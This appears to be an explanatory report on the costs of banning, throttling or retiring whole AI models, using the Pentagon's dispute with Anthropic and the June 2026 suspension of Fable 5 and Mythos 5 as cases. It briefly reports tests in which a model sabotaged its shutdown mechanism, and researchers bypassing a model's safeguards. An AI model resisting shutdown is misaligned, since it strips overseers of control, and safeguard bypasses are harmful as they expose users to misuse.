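# Who bears the cost when a whole AI model is banned, throttled or retired

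## What a model-wide sanction is and whose losses to count

A model-wide sanction is a ban, restriction or withdrawal imposed on every copy of an AI model at once because of something the model or its developer did. A government may order one, or the developer may decide on it alone. Either way, it affects everyone who uses the model, and most of them had nothing to do with the problem. Their losses might make the sanction a stronger threat to the developer, but they might also protect the developer by making the sanction so harmful that nobody is willing to impose it.

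### Models, instances and services

A model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and determine how the system responds to any input. A company runs the model by loading the weights onto servers, and it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Each running copy is an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties the word to one user and one context window (the text available to the model), which makes an instance roughly a single chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

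The same paper compares AI systems with aircraft. A tail number identifies one Boeing 747 with its own maintenance history, while other facts hold for every 747. An aviation authority can therefore ground one aircraft after a hard landing, or the whole type after a design fault. AI has hardly any equivalent of the tail number. Chan and colleagues point out that user accounts and access tokens identify customers or devices, not AI instances.

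People usually reach a model through a service, and one model usually has several: the developer's own chat app, an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends the model requests), and cloud hosts such as Microsoft's Azure, which sell access from their own data centres. Each service can retire the model on a different date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*; business and education customers kept it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked Microsoft's help forum whether his live system was about to go down. The accepted answer gave retirement dates of 31 March for standard deployments and 1 October for the other types. OpenAI's own API is due to drop the last two dated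 versions of the main model on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the chat app did.

One model name can cover several versions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that a text-only chat version was to leave the API in February 2026 while other models called GPT-4o stayed. A claim that a company "withdrew" a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it withdrew and from where. If the developer has published the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware, and a withdrawal doesn't affect those copies. A sanction can therefore be model-wide only if the developer has kept the weights private.

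### Why the penalty moves up from the instance to the model

Suppose an AI agent hired to book travel starts paying with stolen card details. If that instance is shut down, the developer loses nothing and the user almost nothing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that if the law punishes only the instance, the user can commit the same crime again from a new chat window or account, but that punishing the model would disproportionately penalize the "innocent" instances (the quotation marks are Krook's).

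Sellers on online marketplaces have long been able to shed a bad rating by opening a new account, a problem economists have written about as "cheap pseudonyms" for a quarter of a century. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this problem mathematically for AI agents that sell services. In their model, a good reputation brings an agent more business. At each point the agent can keep working honestly, or it can take part of the value that customers have entrusted to it and restart from a worse position. An agent that cheats loses the future income its old reputation would have brought and must pay to get back into business. When the one-off gain is larger than these two costs combined, reputation no longer deters it from cheating.

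This is theory, without data from real markets. In the same comparison, an ordinary chatbot instance would face almost none of either cost, because it has no reputation of its own. People come because of the model's name, and the next instance has the same name and the same weights. Any reputation that could be lost, and the income that goes with it, belongs to the model and the company behind it.

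A developer could in principle use the same trick with a whole model, by withdrawing a disgraced one and bringing it back, slightly altered, under a new name. Gatta and colleagues note that an easily obtained new identity doesn't help much when customers are slow to return. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes arrangements in which agents inherit the collective reputation of whoever created them, so a creator can't escape a bad reputation by making new ones. Something like this probably already applies to well-known developers, since people know who made the replacement.

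Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also consider whom a sanction should target. In *How to Count AIs*, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to find Betty and punish her alone. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then only a penalty on both will deter them, because Anna will confess to everything Betty did and sign her savings over to Betty before a court can seize them.

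For AI, the right target depends on which copies share goals. If all instances of a model have the same goals, ending one conversation is hardly a shutdown, because the others continue. If each instance gets its goals from its user's request, punishing the whole model for what one instance did repeats the mistake of blaming Anna across millions of instances.

Nobody has settled which picture fits today's models. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but a change in behaviour after a prompt is reworded is weak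 grounds for treating millions of instances as one culprit.

The twins have something to lose, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed AI systems do not, because they lack lasting preferences about their own future and a call to a language model often leaves no memory unless developers build one around it. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same difficulty about fines and imprisonment. Both warn against trying to solve this by giving AI systems an interest in their own survival, since such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off.

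Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about incentives. They argue that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, so they will also adapt to legal penalties if they learn of them while they work. A model cannot adapt once it is offline, so even on this view, withdrawing it would have to influence other models or people to work as an incentive.

A model-wide sanction is more likely meant to influence people than the model itself. A model earns money for its developer, and the developer decides how carefully to train, test and monitor it. The sanction therefore makes most sense as a penalty on the developer, but because it is imposed through the product, it also affects everyone who uses it.

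### Bans, throttling and retirement

A ban forbids the use of a model or takes it offline. Throttling leaves the model available but limits its speed, its volume, who may use it or what it may do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes such limits for AI agents, such as cutting an agent off from shared memory or particular tools, and tightening the limits after repeated violations. Retirement is a developer's planned, permanent withdrawal of a model, usually for commercial or technical reasons.

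The developer can ban, throttle or retire a model wherever it controls access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that AI companies prepare a range of such responses, including emergency shutdown, before anything goes wrong. It lists harm to the company among the disincentives to using them.

A government usually has to act through the developer. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an official evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may make a milder request, for measures that reduce the risk. The Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before any request is made.

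Large customers can stop buying, and the largest can press their suppliers to do the same. That pressure gives weight to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. A cloud host can drop or limit a model, but only for customers who reach it through that host.

Much of the evidence about losses comes from retirements, but a retirement is usually not a penalty. OpenAI explains its retirements by the arrival of safer and more capable models, and it recommends a replacement for each model it removes from the API. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It allows shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and a sanction would fall under that exception. OpenAI gave only three months' notice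 that GPT-4o would leave the API on 14 October 2026, although the model seems to belong in the six-month class.

A retirement can show what people lose when a model goes away, but not whether the fear of losing a model makes a developer more careful, because the developer chose the date and nobody was punishing it. The figures probably also understate what a sudden ban would cost a business, since a firm with months of warning can try out the replacement before it has to switch.

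### Who is named and who pays

This report counts the losses of three groups: the developer; downstream businesses, whose product or work runs on a model that another company controls; and dependent users, whose work, routine or emotional life relies on one particular model. Businesses and users are outsiders if they had no part in the misconduct, which excludes a few customers, such as a user who deliberately broke the model's safeguards. Protecting people from harm counts as the sanction's benefit. The report leaves out Krook's "innocent" instances because whether a copy of a model can lose anything is a separate dispute.

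An order may harm many more people than it names. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. As written, the order throttled the models by limiting who could use them. According to Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026), Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including US citizens, to be certain of complying.

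A bakery closure illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose an inspector finds mice and closes the shop for a week. The bakery loses $4,000. This is its direct loss, which is what the sanction costs the offender before any customer claims a refund, sues or leaves. Two cafés that buy its bread lose $5,000 in breakfast sales, and a pensioner who has bought his roll there every morning for twenty years suffers a loss that no invoice will record. The losses to the cafés and the pensioner are the collateral cost.

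The cafés pass $1,500 of their loss back to the bakery through refunds and cancelled orders. That share, 30%, is the pass-through, and the cafés absorb the rest. None of the pensioner's loss reaches the bakery, because the pensioner makes no claim and returns as a customer when the shop reopens.

Deterrent pressure is the loss the baker expects if mice turn up, which is the $5,500 a closure would cost him multiplied by the chance that the inspector closes the shop. A threat is credible only if the person who made it would still choose to carry it out when the time came. If half the street relies on his bread, the inspector may settle for a warning, and a baker who realizes this will spend less on traps.

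Someone who has to decide on a model-wide sanction, or judge one, can take the questions in this order:

1. What does each group lose? The answer depends on which doors close, for how long and with how much warning.
2. How much of the outsiders' loss returns to the developer? Whatever stays with the outsiders hurts people who could not have prevented the misconduct.
3. Does the developer believe the threat? A large loss that nobody expects to happen exerts little pressure, and heavy collateral cost is one reason for a developer to doubt that it will.
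4. Would a narrower measure do? *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes IDs for single instances, which would let someone stop the agents that are causing harm and leave the rest running. Krook objects that a new instance can simply get a new ID, and he sees more promise in tying every agent's actions to an identifiable human, who cannot be replaced so cheaply.

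## Working out what the developer loses

When an AI developer has to switch off one model, it usually loses less than the income that model brought in, because some customers will move to its other models.

### The developer's account

The developer's direct loss is the margin the model would have earned while it was offline, minus the margin the developer keeps because customers move to its other models, plus the cost of getting the model back online. The margin is revenue less the cost of running the model. The cost of getting it back online can include retraining, retesting and legal fees.

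In an invented example, a model would have earned a margin of $160 million during the months it is offline. The developer keeps half of that because customers switch to another of its models. Repair costs $20 million.

direct loss = 160 − 80 + 20 = 100

The loss depends heavily on how much of the margin the developer keeps. A developer with no other model to offer would lose 180, while one that kept nine-tenths of the margin would lose only 36. A ban on one model therefore penalizes a developer with a single product much more severely than one with a close substitute, even if both did the same thing wrong.

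Margin is harder to estimate for AI than for bread, because developers commit to hardware years ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. A developer generally owes such payments whether or not a particular model is running. If the servers sit idle, it saves very little by not serving customers, so it loses nearly the full revenue. A developer that is short of hardware loses much less, because it can give the freed servers to customers it would otherwise have turned away. Anthropic seems to have been short of hardware in mid-2026, since Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* described customer demand as straining its supply.

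None of this includes losses from customers who leave for good, demand refunds or sue. These losses are the second way a sanction costs the developer money, and they can continue long after the model is back. Some customers may leave even though the sanction never applied to them.

### A quarrel over two restrictions

The best-documented estimate of a developer's losses comes from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February and March 2026. The designation allowed the Pentagon to bar the company from military contracts.

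US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treated these facts as undisputed.

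The Pentagon objected to a vendor inserting itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, according to a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X a little over an hour later.

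### How far the ban reached

Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

The formal papers, dated 3 March, were narrower and rested on two laws. Section 3252 let the Department exclude Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, and Section 4713 let it bar Anthropic's goods and services from the Department's supply chain. Under Section 4713, the Department stopped its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on military work but left them free to use Claude for other clients, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

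In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) immediately told customers that the designation applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the Department, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Microsoft's lawyers had reached a similar view. The government also described the Section 3252 designation in court as an exclusion from national security contracts. But on 5 March the Department's chief information officer went further in instructions to staff, giving them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the Department's systems and extending the prohibition to every contract with a defence supplier.

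### What Anthropic expected to lose

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court in a sworn declaration that the company's losses would depend on how broadly customers interpreted the ban. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduced much of the declaration. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Department. If defence contractors and others who depended on the Department for money decided that any dealings with Anthropic were too dangerous, he expected revenue from those customers to fall by 50 to 100 percent. After allowing for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban most broadly, he estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars".

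The direct loss includes the sales that the narrow ban forbids. Anthropic couldn't have kept any of these sales by offering another model, because the designation covered all its products. The gap between hundreds of millions and several billions comes largely from customers who might leave even though the formal designation didn't require them to, so most of the loss Rao feared would have come through the second channel.

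The California court recorded that more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. O'Brien and Toropin named Lockheed Martin among the contractors turning to other suppliers. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single AI vendor. The developer loses the sale even when switching does the customer little harm.

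Rao was also worried about investors. Anthropic had by then raised more than $60 billion from outsiders and earned a little over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling. It needed to raise more to train new models. He described a spiral in which customers avoid a company that seems unable to raise money, and investors avoid a company that is losing customers.

These figures probably overstate Anthropic's loss. They measure revenue rather than margin, so they leave out whatever the company would have saved by serving fewer customers. Anthropic was also asking for emergency relief, which required it to show serious harm, so it had a reason to stress the widest reading in court. Amodei was meanwhile stressing the narrowest reading to customers, and the D.C. Circuit quoted his reassurance back at Anthropic when it found the size of the loss unclear.

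### Two courts, two answers

Because the Department had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage. That law, Section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government replied that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and would have reached the same view had the company stayed silent. It also said it couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly alter a model before delivering it.

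Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Anthropic had no means of accessing, changing or shutting down a model once the Department had it. She also thought the government hadn't acted as though it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei and told him "we are very close here". She held that nothing in Section 3252 allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

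The D.C. Circuit heard the case under Section 4713, and on 8 April it refused to suspend that designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it could not recover the money even if it won, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They found that the military's need to choose its own AI supplier in the middle of a war outweighed that risk. They did not weigh the losses of contractors who had to rebuild products around another model, which might have made the harm look less contained.

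The judges were already divided at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson calling Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting.

The majority did not say that the California court had misread the law it was applying. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 4713 covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, so the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military could do with it. Henderson would have required malicious intent under this law too. The majority also held that the Department's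 failure to follow the required procedure beforehand made no difference to the outcome, and that the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy, prompted the decision.

The two courts disagree outright on whether Anthropic's speech was the cause. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California court gave little weight to what appear to be the same two episodes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the refusals. Amodei had also told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

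Both rulings took effect, so only the narrow ban remains. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the Section 4713 designation as active. A permanent injunction blocks the measures that Lin struck down. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still undecided two days later. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in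 three major cases since 2018.

### What happened to the revenue

Anthropic's annualized revenue (the current pace of sales, projected over a year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion around June, Particle News reported. Hindustan Times put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* put revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion. Investors also kept backing the company, which raised $65 billion in the spring and listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

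Measuring what the designation cost Anthropic would require knowing what the company would have earned in 2026 without it, which nobody can observe. Growing revenue doesn't show that the cost was zero. If Anthropic had lost $3 billion in the first nine months because of the designation, that would be less than a tenth of the $33.1 billion it took in, and at this rate of growth the loss wouldn't be visible in the totals.

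The worst forecast might have been reasonable in March and still not have come true. Rao's estimate of billions assumed that the government's actions would stand, but the widest version lasted only from 27 February until Lin suspended it four weeks later. The ban that survived is close to Rao's narrow reading, which put hundreds of millions at risk. If Anthropic was short of hardware, it could also have sold other customers the capacity that military contractors gave up.

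Anthropic also gained customers from the quarrel. O'Brien and Toropin reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week of the formal designation, and that it became the top AI app in more than 20 countries. The D.C. Circuit cited a message in which Amodei told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes". An estimate of Anthropic's losses therefore needs to include the income that the sanction brought in. A developer whose model had helped criminals break into a hospital would be unlikely to get the same sympathy.

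Growth did slow, to 45 percent over the third quarter, but that doesn't measure the designation's cost either. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and to customers' complaints about several Claude models. In October Anthropic was still warning prospective shareholders that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). My best guess is that the designation caused a real loss towards the lower end of Rao's range and that new customers made up some or all of it, but no published figure shows whether that's right.

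### Whether Anthropic gave way

Anthropic kept both restrictions. After Hegseth's announcement, it wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on them. Amodei kept negotiating for several days and later apologized for the tone of an internal memo about the dispute, but he didn't concede the restrictions. In November, Michael complained on CNBC that the company's terms still ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record, but it confirms that the Department had not got what it wanted.

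So Anthropic kept its position despite a threat that it valued in billions. This is limited evidence about deterrence, because the government threatened Anthropic for openly refusing a customer's terms on a matter the company considered central to its purpose, not for misconduct by a model. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety tests has no such principle to defend, and might respond to a much smaller threat.

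Accepting the government's terms might not have helped Anthropic, although Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it would. The government later said in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. The California court took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. If Anthropic suspected this at the time, it had little reason to comply.

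The figures also don't apply directly to a ban on one model. The designation covered everything Anthropic sold, and it frightened customers who thought that merely dealing with the company could lose them government work. After a ban on a single model, customers could switch to another from the same developer and would have less reason to fear for their own contracts. Someone estimating the cost of such a ban can still use Rao's method of estimating the loss separately for the narrowest and widest readings of the ban that customers might adopt.

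## Working out what businesses built on the model lose

The export-control order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline and left the others on sale, so customers could move to another Claude model without changing supplier. Even so, a business that loses its model loses sales or working time until a substitute is running. It also has to pay to adapt its software and accept any difference in quality or price.

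### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The order to suspend foreign nationals' access arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

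The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Steptoe explained that giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country and needs a licence. A Canadian engineer in Texas is therefore in the same position as one in Toronto, so Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to check every user's nationality in real time, and it had no reliable way to do that, so it switched both models off for everyone.

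Checking passports at login might not have been enough anyway. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the controls could also cover requests that reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic may see only one corporate account even when the staff using it are of several nationalities.

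### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics, and officials offered only verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Steptoe, citing Axios, wrote that Amazon had warned the White House and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose some sales too. The order also had support from a Democratic senator, Mark Kelly, who said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

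Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. After more testing, Anthropic said that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

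Most of the public evidence about how serious the bypass was comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play it down. The government had not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from this whether the order was an overreaction, and businesses had even less information that weekend when they were deciding whether to wait or rebuild.

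### The return

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made several security commitments in exchange.

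Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. It promised to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", so some businesses that relied on those clouds probably waited longer.

Thubron was almost certainly wrong to write, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks while the order was still in force. The Next Web reported on 24 June that the models were still offline, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return the next day, mentioning no earlier return. This matters because an early return would have meant that Anthropic could sort users by nationality within days and could have avoided most of the complete shutdown.

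### What the shutdown interrupted

A program that uses a model through an API names the model in each request. Once the model is offline, those requests fail. If the programmer has specified a backup model, users may notice only a change in the answers. Otherwise, any work that depends on the answers stops, such as replying to customers or automatically reviewing contracts.

Finding every affected program can take a while. Greenberg Traurig told clients to search sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems, and to check for aliases, which are names that may point to a model without showing which one. Some software moves to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it.

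Switching a program to another model may take minutes, but getting permission to rely on that model can take much longer. An insurer that has tested one model on a thousand old claims, for example, doesn't know how another will handle them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to first check their internal policies, promises to customers, limits on handling data, validation procedures and industry rules. It also advised them to record when access stopped and which substitute they used.

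Because the rule depended on nationality, Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, even indirectly. Steptoe thought global firms might eventually have to assign tools to lawyers by citizenship instead of by role. Americans also lost access while the models were off, so the extra cost of the nationality rule in those weeks came mainly from checking who was covered, at least for companies that checked.

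### Documented losses and predicted ones

Very little is documented about what particular businesses lost. The clearest loss outside the United States was non-commercial. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. A group of security specialists argued that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

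NDTV interviewed several Indian technology executives. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said that teams had lost access overnight "with no warning and no recourse" and called it an operational shock for Indian enterprises. He didn't name any of the teams or give a cost. Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz said that entire business processes "can be disrupted" when a model disappears. That is a reasonable warning about dependence, but it doesn't describe an actual disruption. None of the executives gave an example of a missed deadline or a lost contract.

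Fable 5 was also unusually easy to do without. It had been on sale for three days, so almost every business using it had been using something else the week before, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. Some of Fable 5's customers were already receiving answers from Opus 4.8 because, as Thubron noted, Fable 5 passed it some of the requests that its safeguards blocked.

Most businesses probably had a few days of disruption and wasted some integration work. A company that had spent a year fitting its product to one model could lose much more, but the June suspension is a poor basis for estimating how much.

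### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, made the most specific public claim. It sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to building and operating its platform. The order directly covered part of its development team, who were Canadians working from Canada.

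Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that AI was advancing so fast that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* reported Legion's complaint that it had instantly lost the latest tool at the centre of its development work. The coverage of the complaint mentions no sum of money, lost client or missed court date.

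It is hard to believe that the loss was "existential" when the tool was three days old. The argument about competition is also weaker than it sounds, because every rival that used Fable 5 lost it on the same evening. Legion could have fallen behind companies that used other developers' models, but it could have bought access to those models too.

Legion had a better argument because some of its staff were Canadian. If Anthropic had found a way to check nationality and restored Fable 5 for Americans only, rivals with all-American teams would have regained access while part of Legion's team stayed locked out. A narrower order would then have been better for most businesses but worse for Legion.

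Legion did not sue Anthropic, which had switched the model off to obey an order that only the government could lift. Legion argued that the order went beyond what two laws on exports and economic emergencies allowed and that it also broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime. Either remedy would have restored access without compensating Legion for the days already lost.

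The company dropped the case once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended before the court ruled on that question, so the next business in Legion's position will have no decision to rely on.

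### Who pays under the contract

If Legion had sued Anthropic, the suspension clause in Anthropic's commercial terms would have been a further problem. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause as it stood a month before the order. Anthropic may suspend the service if the law prohibits providing it, if there is a security risk, if the customer breaks the rules, if serving the customer would materially raise Anthropic's costs, or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off. Under the clause, Anthropic "will have no liability" for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost profits.

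For other failures, the terms exclude lost profits and revenue and cap direct damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas. Suppose a software company paid Anthropic $40,000 over the past year and lost $300,000 in sales because of a suspension. It would recover nothing under the suspension clause, and at most $40,000 even if it proved some other breach. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce limits they consider unreasonable.

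Anthropic has since changed its commercial terms. ConductAtlas captured a new version on 21 October 2026 but has not checked whether the suspension clause changed, so a business should read the current text before relying on any of this.

The quoted clause doesn't mention service credits, the discounts on future bills that some suppliers give after an outage, though a large customer may have negotiated them privately. Most API customers pay for what they use. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* put Fable 5's price at $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A customer that can't send requests isn't charged, so there is usually no fee to refund. Anthropic loses the income from those requests, while the customer loses sales, pays for overtime and deals with complaints from its own clients.

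Subscribers to the chat service had a better chance of getting some money back. The Vietnamese outlet VTC News reported that Anthropic emailed customers a partial refund offer. It covered people who bought or upgraded a plan between 10 am on 9 June and midnight on 14 June, Pacific time. They also had to cancel before 20 June, according to Happy Mag. The offer excluded people who subscribed in May, even if they kept paying only because Fable 5 had arrived.

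VTC News collected reports from online forums that refunds came through more often in the European Union, where consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Some Americans said they had cancelled in time and received no refund. These are anecdotes, but they fit Anthropic's rules. *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* allows refunds within 14 days of purchase in the European Economic Area and the UK, with the amount reduced according to use. A customer in Lyon who upgraded on 11 June could still request a refund on 22 June, after the special offer had closed.

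Small businesses may not benefit from the European right. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the region define a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. A freelance translator who bought a Claude plan for work could fall outside that definition. Anyone using the API comes under the commercial terms instead.

Subscribers who stayed also got slightly less than they had expected. According to VTC News, the original launch offer ran until 23 June. After the model returned, Anthropic included Fable 5 in most paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of a customer's weekly usage limit, and charged extra after that. Counting partial days, subscribers had the model at no extra charge for about eleven days instead of about two weeks. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reported the shortfall.

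### The same month, with two months' notice

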